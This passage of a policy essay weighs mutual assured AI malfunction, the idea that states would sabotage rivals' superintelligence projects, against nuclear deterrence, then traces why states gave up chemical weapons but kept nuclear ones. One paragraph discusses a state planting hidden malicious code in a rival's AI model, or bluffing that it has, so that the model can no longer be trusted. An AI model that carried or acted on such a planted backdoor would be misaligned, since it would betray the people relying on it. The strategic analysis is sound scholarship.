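| Whether the victim can repair the damage | No | Often, in months or years |
| Whether the victim can hit back | Only with what it has not already fired | Yes, with its full arsenal |

Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), a state retaliates only after it is attacked, whereas under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) it attacks first, in peacetime, to stop a rival from reaching superintelligence. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to get away with a first strike. A government with missile submarines at sea could wait to find out whether an alarm was false,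 because the submarines would survive a strike, but a government that waits too long over a rival's AI may lose the ability to respond.

The last row of the table matters most for whether anyone would believe a threat of sabotage. A country retaliating after a nuclear attack has already suffered enormous damage and has little reason to hold back, whereas one that bombs a data centre still has everything to lose and faces a rival whose forces are intact. Wildeford and Delaney conclude in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that the victim's threats to retaliate could deter the sabotage. They point out that American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and that China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

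*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the difference as a formula. Let V be the value of winning, D the damage from retaliation, I the fixed cost of acting, and π the chance that a nuclear first strike disarms the enemy. The strike pays only if V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D)/π. If D is 100 and I is 1, V has to be more than 102 when π is one half, and more than 910 when π is one tenth. Doubling D roughly doubles both figures, so the prospect of nuclear retaliation discourages an attack. In the paper's model of an AI race, the corresponding threshold does not depend on D. The disaster in that model is an AI catastrophe that would hit every country, and a country that holds back is no safer, because its rival may cause the catastrophe anyway. Fear of disaster therefore doesn't slow the race in the model, and any deterrent has to come from a penalty that falls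 on the racing country in particular, which MAIM attempts to supply.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that MAIM is preemption and say critics should stop judging it by the standards of retaliation. They compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, which looked fairly contained when they wrote in September 2025. Since the war of February 2026, the comparison supports the critics at least as well.

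Hendrycks and Khoja make a stronger case about attribution. Wildeford and Delaney object that a state may not know who attacked it, which would ruin a threat of retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't require a state to know, because a government that expects sabotage has a reason not to race, whoever the saboteur is. That is true when sabotage is meant only to obstruct a project. But they also want the lower rungs of the escalation ladder to warn a rival that it is going too far, and an anonymous attack is a poor warning, which the victim might even mistake for a software bug.

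### How well sabotage would have to work

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr argue, in the RAND critique that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that sabotage may be too small a penalty to deter a state from racing. If a state loses its AI programme whether it stops voluntarily or its rivals wreck it, it may as well race and hope that the sabotage fails.

By a rough calculation, sabotage would need a high chance of success to deter a race. Suppose superintelligence would be worth 20 times the cost of the project, and a failed project loses only that cost. Racing then has a positive expected value unless sabotage has at least a 95 percent chance of succeeding. If successful sabotage also brought a further penalty equal to half the value of superintelligence, a chance of about 63 percent would be enough to deter racing.

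Strategists call the first kind of threat deterrence by denial, because it works by making the project likely to fail, and the second deterrence by punishment. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects sabotage to cause only delays, so that MAIM would have to rely on punishment. He objects that punishment carries a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation. Abecassis himself opposes the race, and MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, has called for a treaty whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre.

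Abecassis's doubts about denial are mostly practical. Developers monitor a model closely during training, so after an attack they can return to the last good copy. He notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have. Malicious code would have to spread across different kinds of hardware under different operators, any of whom could stop it by turning off the power. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but both sides continued more slowly. Mazarr thinks physical attacks would do no better, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

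Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined racer. If rivals aim their threats mainly at an intelligence recursion, the racer has a reason to choose safer methods. Protecting a project from sabotage would also take money and effort away from research, even if no attack came. A government that fortified its data centres and refused to negotiate would reveal its intentions to its rivals.

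A delay can also matter more than Abecassis allows. Wildeford and Delaney estimated in 2025 that China was about six months behind the United States. Delaying the leader by six months would erase a lead of that size if the follower could keep working in the meantime. But the saboteur would probably have to attack repeatedly, and each attack would teach the victim how to protect itself. The victim could also attack the follower's project, as happened in the exercises.

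Delaney's review suggests a subtler method, in which China might plant hidden malicious code in an American model, or merely say that it had. The United States could then no longer trust the model with sensitive military work. This wouldn't stop American companies from selling AI, but it could matter a great deal to a president considering whether to follow an AI system's advice to launch a disarming strike. A bluff requires almost no resources and destroys nothing, so it would be much less likely than a missile to start a war.

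The objection that sabotage cannot reliably stop a project therefore holds, but only against the most ambitious version of MAIM. Threats that make racing harder, or its results less trustworthy, could still influence a government that is undecided about whether to race.

### Seeing a recursion begin

A threat to attack an AI project when it reaches a certain point is useful only if the state making the threat can tell when that happens. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubts that the United States or China could tell. Better algorithms and training methods may matter as much as the chips and data centres that governments can count. His example is DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025, which cost far less to develop than comparable American models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised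 them.

A breakthrough might also come too fast for spies to report it and governments to act. Intelligence services would have to watch at least a dozen American laboratories and several Chinese ones, some spread over many sites. They would also have to allow for deception, because a developer that fears sabotage has reason to look less advanced than it is.

Arnold adds that the spying could lead to theft, since an agent who can see how far a project has come can often steal from it. The IAPS review observes that anyone who wants MAIM to work should not want AI companies to adopt the very highest level of security, because rivals need to be able to see how their projects are progressing. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article defends the proposal by arguing that theft is a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Theft does narrow the gap, but it also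 gives another government a dangerous model, and lax security would let in criminals as well as spies.

Even with perfect spying, states would have to decide which advances justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney borrow the term "salami slicing" for a rival that advances in steps too small to justify one. AI research can advance this way because developers automate a little more of it with each model. Abecassis also thinks a recursion, in which AI runs its own research, is about as late a trigger as anyone could choose. AI that can program well enough to be commercially useful may be only a short step from that point. Developers cannot predict exactly what their next model will be able to do, and they often find ways to get more out of it after training.

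He also argues that the plan is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections, but a state needs a trigger it can monitor before it can make the threat, and it needs the inspections to monitor that trigger.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from a recursion to superintelligence at months or years, which is long enough to notice and respond. They also argue that deterrence does not require a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, but they have never specified how destructive, and no rival has tried to find out. Delaney makes a similar point about Russian drones. Nobody has defined exactly what a drone must do before a NATO country shoots it down, but Russia would probably send more of them if it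 knew that none would be shot down.

These examples involve acts that a government can easily avoid, such as shutting down a foreign power grid. AI companies, however, automate their research because it is cheaper and faster, and would do so even without foreign rivals. A vague threat against something so routine will either be ignored or make every new model look like a provocation. Vagueness would do less harm if the red line concerned something rarer and easier to see. Abecassis proposes drawing it much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, and accepts that this would delay many of AI's benefits. His proposal would also avoid the circularity, because a state could see much of what it needed to without inspections.

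### A suspicion with two explanations

Suppose country B's spies report that the leading AI company in country A has moved most of its chips from serving customers to internal research, stopped publishing papers, and released two much better models in quick succession. The company's AI may have started to speed up its own development, or the company may be preparing a large product launch after a good year.

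| | A's AI is speeding up research | A is making ordinary progress |
|--|--|--|
| B waits | B may lose its last chance to stop A from dominating it | B loses nothing |
| B sabotages the project | B gains time if the attack works and risks retaliation in any case | B has attacked a business, risks retaliation and gives A a reason to hide its next project |

The choice depends on how likely B thinks the alarming explanation is. Say that domination by A would cost B 100, that the risk of retaliation costs 20 on average, and that sabotage has an even chance of preventing domination. If the probability of the alarming explanation is q, waiting costs 100q and sabotage costs 20 + 50q. B does better to attack only if q is above 40 percent. (This is the threshold from Patell and Guest's model, c/V, divided by the chance that the attack works.)

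B's evidence may not make it that confident. If B's analysts gave the alarming explanation a 10 percent chance before the report, and such a report is three times as likely if the explanation is true as if it is false, they should now put it at 25 percent. B should then wait, even though in one case out of four the alarming explanation will be true and B will have failed to act on it.

If B had better weapons, so that sabotage worked 90 percent of the time, the threshold would drop to about 22 percent and B would attack on the same evidence, even though three out of four such attacks would hit a harmless project. This is a conflict within MAIM, because sabotage has to be very reliable to deter a determined racer, but the more reliable it is, the weaker the evidence a frightened government will act on.

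Time pressure makes the conflict worse. If B expects A to improve its defences over the next two months, cutting an attack's chance of success from 90 percent to 50, B has a reason to attack now, even though two more months of spying might clear A of suspicion. Arnold describes how this could become a spiral. A knows that B may attack on suspicion, so A considers disabling B's cyber forces first, and B knows that A may do this. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr feared the same outcome, which they called "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

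B can also choose a step on the escalation ladder between waiting and a full attack. When q is 25 percent, a minor cyberattack with a retaliation risk of 2 and a 10 percent chance of working gives B an expected loss of 24.5. The expected loss is 25 from waiting and 32.5 from a major attack with an even chance of success. The minor attack is slightly better than waiting, and it might prompt A to explain what it is doing. But waiting becomes the better choice if the retaliation risk rises from 2 to 3, which could easily happen if A mistook the intrusion for the start of a larger attack.

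Hendrycks and Khoja would say that the race to superintelligence creates B's dilemma and that MAIM gives B better ways to handle it. They have a point, since B would be just as unsure about A without MAIM, and regular talks between the two governments would help. But under MAIM, B would also prepare its attacks in advance and A would leave its data centres exposed, and both steps make it easier to act on a false alarm. This narrower version of the RAND objection still holds, and it is the most serious objection because a mistake could start a war.

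*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, contends that MAIM never settles into a Nash equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour. That is too strong, since any game with a finite number of players and choices has at least one equilibrium if the players may act at random. But even in equilibrium, nuclear powers might still attack each other from time to time. If nobody races, there is no reason to keep attacking, and once the attacks stop, racing becomes attractive again. Games with this structure usually settle into a pattern of occasional cheating and occasional attacks.

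### Whether governments would act

MAIM depends on leaders believing that a superintelligent rival could dominate them. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that leaders will believe this firmly enough to act. Governments regard training an AI model as normal and firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous, and MAIM would require them to take nearly the opposite view. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that norms follow strategic realities, and that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. But by the time governments adopted MAD, they had tested hydrogen bombs and seen photographs of Hiroshima. They would have to accept MAIM's norms before anyone had seen a superintelligence.

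In his review, Delaney puts the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months at about 25 percent. He gets this by multiplying three estimates: a 70 percent chance that China will expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 percent chance that China will then respond with sabotage, and a 60 percent chance that the United States will then back down rather than risk a world war. By his own definitions, the chance of such a delay should be higher. He counts China's sabotage as having happened only if it delays American AI by six months, so a delay of that length requires only the first two steps, which multiply to 42 percent. The 25 percent is the chance that the United States also backs down.

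These are one researcher's guesses, and the result is sensitive to small changes in them. Lowering all three by ten percentage points cuts it from 25 percent to 15, and raising them by ten lifts it to 39. Even so, the guesses suggest that neither side of the debate should be confident. An American government would take a considerable risk either by dismissing the danger of sabotage or by relying on mutual sabotage to keep the peace.

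Russia has less hope than China of catching up in AI, so it has more to gain from stopping everyone else. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that a country in this position might turn to preventive war if it could neither disrupt its rivals' projects nor steal their models. Every additional country that watches the leader could also misread the evidence and start a war.

### Alternatives from 2026

Two RAND proposals from 2026 recommend almost the opposite of MAIM. Under Mazarr's, which he calls "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would work harder to learn what its rivals were doing, and keep investing so that it never fell far behind. Above all, it would make its AI industry and the rest of society hard to cripple, by dispersing and defending data centres, protecting infrastructure and preparing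 to keep working through disruptions. It would also keep enough ways to retaliate that no attacker could expect to escape the consequences, which is the part of MAD that MAIM leaves out.

Frelinger and Mueller's "AGI Rideout" likewise proposes a strategy that aims neither to win the race nor to slow it. It calls for making the AI industry more resilient and finding new ways to counter whatever weapons an adversary develops with AI. If these countermeasures worked, a country could let a rival pull ahead for a while without being at its mercy, and would have less reason to attack it.

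Whether to harden data centres or leave them exposed depends largely on how superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects it to come in a thousand small steps, reaching some fields years before others. No single moment would then give one country absolute power, so a preventive attack would achieve little. Hendrycks and Khoja expect recursive self-improvement to produce a sudden leap. If they are right, a well-protected American data centre would look to China like a weapon it could no longer stop, and Mazarr's advice to harden data centres would make that moment more dangerous. Mazarr accepts that a single, clear threshold on the way to superintelligence would change his analysis. He reports that Chinese experts, for now, mostly see a gradual contest in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model.

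*AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* proposes keeping the threat of sabotage but putting it under international control. Under this "Multi-Sovereign MAIM", an international organisation would control computing power and share the means of deterrence with every participating nation. This would address several of the objections, because members would agree on the red lines and no state would have to judge the evidence alone. But governments would first have to hand over their computing power, the most valuable resource in the race, and if they trusted one another enough to do that, they would have much less need to threaten sabotage.

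## Why states gave up chemical weapons and kept nuclear ones

States can restrain a rival's project by agreement as well as by threat, and they have agreed to limit weapons even with enemies they deeply distrusted. Nearly all states have renounced chemical weapons, but the nuclear powers have kept nuclear arsenals for eight decades. Explaining that difference would help predict the military uses of AI that states might give up.

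### When arms control works

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) compares attempts to limit weapons from the crossbow to the cluster bomb, and concludes that arms control is most likely to succeed when it is both desirable and feasible.

The desirability of limiting a weapon depends on its military value and its "perceived horribleness". A weapon may seem horrible because of the wounds it causes, the harm it does to civilians, or the danger that it will upset the political order or make a crisis less stable. A government wants to keep a useful weapon for itself and deny it to its enemies, so a limit is attractive when the government would rather nobody had the weapon than everybody did. Scharre and Lamberth consider military value the most important factor.

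The feasibility of arms control depends partly on how clear the rule is. "No gas" is easier to understand, and to follow in war, than a rule that permits gas against some targets. States must also be able to comply in practice. In the early twentieth century, maritime law required submarines to surface and give warning before sinking merchant ships. Germany tried at first to obey this rule in the First World War, but even a lightly armed merchant ship could threaten a surfaced submarine, and the restraint did not last. States also need some way to verify that others are complying. Agreement is easier when few states have to join, which helped the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War.

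Whether a ban is legally binding matters much less. Governments broke treaties on gas and on the bombing of cities, yet the two superpowers refrained from deploying neutron bombs without a treaty. States hold back mainly because of reciprocity, the expectation that an enemy will answer a violation with one of its own. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* cites a study by James Morrow of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that when one side broke the laws of war, the other almost always did too.

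They call the contrast between nuclear and chemical weapons the "best illustration" of desirability. Nuclear weapons cause more suffering, kill more civilians and do more lasting damage than chemical weapons, so horror doesn't explain why states gave up only the chemical ones. On this account, states kept nuclear weapons because these give their owners a power that no other weapon does.

This explanation needs separate evidence that gas had little military value. Otherwise it is circular, because the only reason to think gas had little value would be that states gave it up, which is the fact being explained.

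### The military case against gas

In *Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?*, the historian Bret Devereaux (2020) argues that the great powers gave up gas because it does not work well for armies like theirs.

An army can protect its soldiers from chemical weapons cheaply, but nothing they could wear would stop a one-ton bomb. By his figures, a modern gas mask with filters costs about $270 and a protective suit about $200, together less than a soldier's rifle. An enemy can therefore make a chemical arsenal of many thousands of tons nearly useless by spending a few hundred dollars per soldier.

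Killing people with gas also takes far more material than most people imagine. In 1995 a cult released about five litres of sarin in crowded, enclosed trains on the Tokyo subway, conditions close to ideal for an attacker, and killed 13 people. An army attacking in the open air would need tons. Most nerve agents are expensive and do not keep for long. Mustard gas is cheaper and keeps well, but it is so much less lethal that the major powers of the Second World War each stockpiled tens of thousands of tons of it.

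The weather can ruin a gas attack, as Scharre and Lamberth's history of the First World War shows. In January 1915 Germany fired 18,000 tear-gas shells at Russian positions near Bolimów, but the cold turned the gas to liquid, and it had no effect. When the British released chlorine at Loos that September, it hung between the trenches and then blew back over their own men. Even the German success at Ypres in April brought little lasting gain, partly because German soldiers were reluctant to advance into the cloud.

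According to the medical review *Trauma-toxicology*, armies in the First World War used about 125,000 tons of chemical agents, which killed about 90,000 people and injured another 1.3 million. That is around 1.4 tons for each death, and gas caused less than 1 percent of the war's 17 million deaths.

The same figures show why some officers still valued gas. It injured about 14 people for every one it killed, and a soldier who cannot see or breathe properly is also out of action. *Overall View of Chemical and Biochemical Weapons*, a history, agrees that gas failed to end the trench stalemate but describes it as an important tactical weapon, which the armies used in almost every large battle and in growing proportions. Devereaux thinks a ton of high explosive did more than a ton of gas, which is plausible if the measure is deaths but less obvious if it is soldiers put out of action.

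His argument is stronger for later wars. After 1918 the best armies learned to survive heavy firepower by hiding, spreading out and moving fast, and to attack by going around strong positions. The political scientist Stephen Biddle calls this the "modern system". Mustard gas contaminates ground for days, so an army that uses it blocks its own advance. Sarin clears quickly, but the enemy's soldiers have masks and the crews of modern armoured vehicles can seal themselves in. Both superpowers spent the Cold War looking for a good use for their chemical arsenals. American planners treated gas mainly as a step towards nuclear escalation, and Soviet planners treated it as a substitute when they ran short of small nuclear weapons. Devereaux thinks that by the end neither had found a use that justified the trouble.

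He also notes that the United States, Russia, China and India destroyed their chemical stockpiles but stayed out of the treaties against land mines and cluster munitions, weapons their generals still expect to need. Later events have supported his argument. In 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the land-mine treaty because they feared a Russian invasion, but none of them proposed to leave the Chemical Weapons Convention.

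But uselessness cannot fully explain why states gave up chemical weapons. A reader commenting on Devereaux's essay observed that no government would bother to sign a treaty against toy guns. States negotiated over gas for most of a century because they thought it could still hurt them. Scharre and Lamberth note that gas is useful even against soldiers with masks, because soldiers who fear an attack have to fight in them, which makes it harder to see, breathe and shoot straight. They argue that far more states would use gas for that reason alone if military value were all that mattered.

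### Taboo and retaliation

Two other explanations for the restraint are moral revulsion and fear. In *Norms and Deterrence* (1996), the political scientists Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald make the case for revulsion. They argue that a taboo, a shared belief that decent states do not use a certain weapon, developed against gas and later against nuclear weapons. Besides adding a penalty for using a weapon, a taboo affects what governments think their interests are and which weapons their armies prepare to use.

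Fear of retaliation in kind is the more familiar explanation. When Britain, France and the Soviet Union joined the Geneva Protocol of 1925, they declared that it would stop binding them if an enemy broke it. In effect, they promised only not to use chemical weapons first. Scharre and Lamberth describe the result in the Second World War as "mutual assured suffering".

Price and Tannenwald accept that this fear existed, but ask why gas inspired it when other weapons did not. Fear of retaliation did not stop the bombing of cities or submarine attacks on merchant ships, both of which killed far more civilians in the Second World War than gas used on the battlefield. They think gas was different because statesmen had already singled it out as a weapon that an army might decide not to use.

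### Testing the explanations

If states gave up gas only because they could do without it, we would expect them to avoid it against well-equipped armies but use it against people without masks. If fear of retaliation stopped them, we would expect them to use it against anyone who could not reply in kind. If the taboo stopped them, we would expect them to hold back even when gas would help and nobody could retaliate.

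| Attacker and target | Did the attacker use gas? | Could the target reply in kind? | Did the target have good protection? |
|--|--|--|--|
| Germany and Britain, 1939–45 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Japan against China, 1937–45 | Yes | No | No |
| United States against Japan, 1941–45 | No | Hardly | In part |
| Iraq against Iran, 1980s | Yes | Hardly | No |
| Iraq against the American-led coalition, 1991 | No | Yes | Yes |
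| Syria's government against rebel areas | Yes | No | No |
| Russia against Ukraine since 2022 | Tear gas, according to Ukraine | No | In part |

Most cases in the table fit both explanations, dispensability and fear of retaliation. An army that can afford masks can usually afford chemical weapons too, so few historical cases can distinguish between the explanations.

The most famous case of armies holding back from gas is the European war of 1939–45. Hitler and Stalin had few scruples about killing, and Germany murdered people in gas chambers during much of the war, so moral revulsion among the leaders cannot explain why their armies did not use gas in battle. Devereaux doubts that fear of retaliation can explain it either. He argues that Stalin, with German troops outside Moscow, would have used anything that promised to win. But gas offered only a small advantage, and fear of retaliation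 only had to outweigh that. Gas's low military value and the fear of retaliation therefore explain the restraint better together than either does alone. British planning fits this explanation. According to Scharre and Lamberth, Britain intended to fight German troops on the beaches with high explosive, which it thought more effective, and to keep gas for captured ports, where the dockworkers would have no masks.

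The taboo had a less direct effect on this war. Price and Tannenwald note that historians usually cite the armies' lack of preparation as one reason for restraint, and that legal and moral opposition between the wars had helped keep gas out of ordinary training and doctrine. As a result, troops were not ready to use gas when a general might have wanted it.

The Pacific war is stronger evidence for the taboo. Japanese soldiers were dug into caves and tunnels, where gas would have been very effective, and Japan had little ability to retaliate against the United States. American forces still did not use gas. In 1943 President Franklin Roosevelt promised that the United States would never use it unless an enemy did first. The country might have broken that promise if it had invaded Japan, because American planners were considering gas for the invasion when the war ended.

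Iraq fits the military explanation well. It turned to gas during its war with Iran in the 1980s, after its attempts at mobile warfare had failed and Iranian infantry were attacking in waves. Some Iranian units did not have enough rifles or masks. In 1991, three years after that war ended, Saddam Hussein still had chemical weapons and no new moral objection to using them. But he did not use them against the American-led coalition, whose troops had protective equipment and whose leading members had nuclear weapons.

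The taboo did affect what Iraqi officials said. Iraq did not admit to using gas until the last year of its war with Iran, and when it did, it endorsed the general rule against using it and pleaded self-defence. Price and Tannenwald contrast this with Germany, which argued openly in 1915 that gas was no crueller than shells. They also think the rule was weaker outside Europe from the beginning. Italy excused its use of gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s by calling the Ethiopians uncivilised, and in 1988 the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, told Europeans that the matter looked different from their "civilized continent".

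Syria's government used gas mostly against besieged civilians, who had no protection and no means to retaliate. Devereaux adds that the government was short of modern munitions. Its alternative to gas was often a barrel full of explosives and scrap metal, so chemical weapons were more useful to Syria than they would have been to the United States.

Soon after the sarin attack near Damascus in August 2013, Price (2013) argued that the episode had strengthened the taboo, since both sides denied using gas. He observed in another article that the attack had moved other governments to act when more than 100,000 casualties had not (Price (2013), in *The World's Red Line*). Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention within weeks, under threat of American air strikes, and gave up the stockpile it declared. But it continued to attack with chlorine, an ordinary industrial chemical, and in 2017 it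 used sarin again. The taboo made the political consequences of using gas worse for Syria's government, but not enough to stop the attacks.

### Tear gas in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the hardest case to classify. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Convention, has issued three reports on samples from the Ukrainian front. In the first, OPCW (2024), two laboratories, working separately, found the tear gas CS in a grenade from a trench and in the soil beside it. The second, OPCW (2025), issued in February 2025, confirmed CS in every grenade that investigators had collected from the dugouts at two positions. The third, issued that June, covered seven samples, including the remains of a drone, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Chemical weapons watchdog again finds banned tear gas in Ukraine samples*.

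These reports confirmed the chemical but did not identify who used it. Russia and Ukraine accuse each other (The Moscow Times, 2025). In November 2026 Ukraine published an investigation, carried out with OPCW help, of an incident in September 2024. Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026) describes the investigation as the first to link the use of CS to the Russian military. The evidence includes a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel showing a grenade falling on Ukrainian soldiers. Ukraine counts about 14,000 similar incidents, 3,000 of which left soldiers needing medical care.

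*Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that the OPCW considers Ukraine's handling of the evidence to meet its standards. The OPCW has not itself ruled on who dropped the grenade. Russia's envoy claimed that the report relies on a fabricated post. The United States went further in 2024 and accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. The Kremlin denied the accusation.

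Police in many countries use CS, a tear gas, on rioters, but the Convention forbids soldiers to use it as a method of warfare, even though they may use deadlier weapons such as rifles. A ban on all gas is easier to maintain than a ban on the deadliest kinds, because a soldier in a trench cannot easily tell one cloud from another. The gas war of 1914–18 began with tear gas. France tried tear-gas grenades in August 1914, Germany responded with irritant shells, and within nine months German troops were releasing chlorine.

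Much of the front in Ukraine is static, and tear gas can drive soldiers out of a dugout into the open. Devereaux's argument covers only lethal agents, but his reasoning implies that chemicals would return in a war like this. Fear of retaliation in kind should not restrain Russia, because Ukraine has no chemical arsenal. Yet the OPCW's published findings from the front concern CS, a tear gas, not nerve agents. Either nerve agents would be of little use against soldiers with masks, or Russia thinks the political consequences would be too serious.

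Russia already faces some diplomatic consequences. In late November 2026, officials from 34 countries and the European Union called on it to stop using tear gas, as Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026) reports. That week Russia also failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the OPCW's Executive Council, according to UNN's *росія вчетверте поспіль не потрапила до Виконавчої ради ОЗХЗ* (2026). It received only 46 votes and lost to Poland and Estonia.

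Across these cases, the low military value of gas best explains why strong armies avoid using it against one another. Fear of retaliation strengthened that restraint, and the taboo helps explain why governments that use gas nearly always deny it. The taboo's independent effect was clearest in the Pacific, where it restrained the United States, a democracy that was already winning.

### From a loophole to a ban

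Governments banned gas before anyone had used it on a large scale. At the Hague conference of 1899 they renounced projectiles that spread asphyxiating gases, though nobody had yet built any. Price and Tannenwald think the delegates agreed largely because they did not expect the promise to matter. The ban covered only projectiles, and when Germany released 170 tons of chlorine at Ypres, it pointed out that the gas had come from cylinders. However, Germany had already broken the rule twice with irritant shells that did little harm.

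After the First World War, the chemical industry and the armies' gas departments exaggerated the danger of future gas attacks, the industry to win tariffs and the departments to keep their budgets. This frightened the public into demanding a ban. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a committee of experts unanimously recommended treating gas like any other weapon and forbidding only its use against cities. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, instead pushed through a complete ban on its use. France never ratified the resulting treaty, so it did not take effect, but diplomats reused its wording in the Geneva Protocol of 1925.

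Price and Tannenwald conclude that the taboo owes a great deal to luck. They argue that without the careless promise of 1899, later governments could not have presented each new ban as a restatement of an old one. Luck may explain why the rule existed, but not why armies kept it. The same conference also banned dropping projectiles from balloons, and a 1907 agreement forbade bombarding undefended towns by any means, but those rules collapsed once air forces believed that bombing cities could win wars. In an interview for BackStory's *Rules of Engagement*, Price says that people became used to pictures of civilians killed from the air, but never to pictures of civilians choking on gas.

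The Geneva Protocol covered biological weapons as well as gas. The United States signed it but did not ratify it for fifty years. During the Senate debate in the 1920s, David Reed of Pennsylvania objected that the treaty would force American troops to blow up or bayonet enemies they might otherwise blind for an hour and capture.

President Richard Nixon's decisions of November 1969 allow an unusually direct comparison between chemical and biological weapons. The public was angry about both. A nerve-agent test in Utah had apparently killed thousands of sheep, and an accident on Okinawa had revealed American chemical weapons there that the Japanese government did not know about. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep both kinds of weapons. But the president's scientific advisers argued that biological weapons were slow, unpredictable and hard to store, and added nothing for a country that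 had nuclear weapons. Nearly all of Nixon's senior advisers agreed, but they wanted to keep chemical weapons.

Nixon followed their recommendation. He renounced biological weapons entirely and ordered the stockpile destroyed, but for lethal chemical weapons he only repeated the American promise not to use them first. The army kept its chemical stocks, and in 1987 it began making new nerve-gas shells. Public disgust had brought both kinds of weapons to Nixon's attention, but he chose which to give up based on their perceived military value.

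The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. It had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which does have inspectors, came only in 1993, after the Cold War ended. Lena Trabucco, a specialist in military law, argues in an essay for the Hoover Institution that inspection and near-universal condemnation made the ban stronger than the Geneva Protocol.

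Member states finished destroying their declared stockpiles in 2023, having eliminated about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents under the OPCW's supervision. That total covers only what they admitted to having. Russia announced in 2017 that it had finished, but in March 2018 a Russian-designed nerve agent poisoned a former spy in the English city of Salisbury, and Britain blamed the Russian state. The stockpile and factories an army would need are much harder to hide than the few grams needed for an assassination.

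### Why the bomb is different

None of Devereaux's reasons for dismissing gas applies to nuclear weapons. Masks and suits for a million soldiers would cost around half a billion dollars at his prices, but even a missile shield costing trillions could not stop a Russian attack. A single warhead can destroy the centre of a city in any weather, and it lasts for decades with maintenance.

Nuclear weapons also have no substitute as a deterrent, because nothing else lets a small country threaten to destroy a great power's cities within an hour. Chemical weapons are easier to replace, since high explosives or guided missiles can do most of what gas does on the battlefield.

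Nuclear weapons made it easier to renounce chemical and biological ones. Nixon's advisers could recommend giving up biological weapons because the United States had a more reliable way to retaliate, as did the nuclear powers that later joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. The bargain was less attractive to states without nuclear weapons. Price and Tannenwald describe how Arab governments objected to giving up chemical weapons, which some people called the poor man's atomic bomb, while Israel kept its undeclared nuclear arsenal. Egypt and North Korea still have not joined the Convention, and Israel has signed but not ratified it.

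The success of chemical disarmament is weaker evidence that nuclear disarmament can succeed than it first appears, because the great powers still had nuclear weapons, a more effective means of mass killing, when they gave up chemical ones.

### Not using and not possessing

For nearly seventy years, the international rule on chemical weapons was only a rule against using them. Nuclear weapons are still at that stage. A treaty banning them outright came into force in 2021, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it.

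Tannenwald attributes much of the restraint since 1945 to a nuclear taboo. In her work with Price, she argues that the taboo developed some time after Hiroshima, especially once the hydrogen bomb produced explosions too large to be proportionate by any ordinary standard. Most Americans had supported the atomic attacks, which continued a firebombing campaign that had already burned much of urban Japan. The taboo eventually covered every nuclear weapon, including small ones that an army could use on a battlefield without civilians, and it helped defeat plans to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions.

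Tannenwald's main evidence is restraint that fear of retaliation cannot explain. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Korea, or to save the French at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam in 1954, although no enemy could then have done it comparable harm. In 1991 American officials effectively ruled out using them against Iraq, which had none, even though a small one might have worked well against troops in the desert. Tannenwald argues that American leaders had come to see nuclear use as something their country did not do. A theory of deterrence based only on physical damage would leave out this part of what restrained them.

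Tannenwald and Price admit that other things mattered too, including the shortage of bombs, doubts about their effectiveness, the opinion of allies and chance. Critics give these more weight, and point out that the United States never faced a real test, in which its vital interests were at stake and nuclear weapons were the only way out. Tannenwald and Price reply that American leaders in the 1950s considered using the bomb over matters far short of survival, something later presidents would have found unthinkable. They think the taboo raised the threshold for considering nuclear use.

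The political scientist T. V. Paul calls the non-use of nuclear weapons a tradition rather than a taboo, one that states keep partly to protect their reputations and could abandon more easily than a taboo. For "Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran" (2017), Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran in which a nuclear attack on a city would save the lives of 20,000 American soldiers. A clear majority approved of the attack, even when it would kill two million Iranian civilians. Approving an attack in a survey is much easier than ordering one, and presidents also hear from generals and allies. Still, the result suggests that public revulsion would not reliably stop a president who believed the bomb would work.

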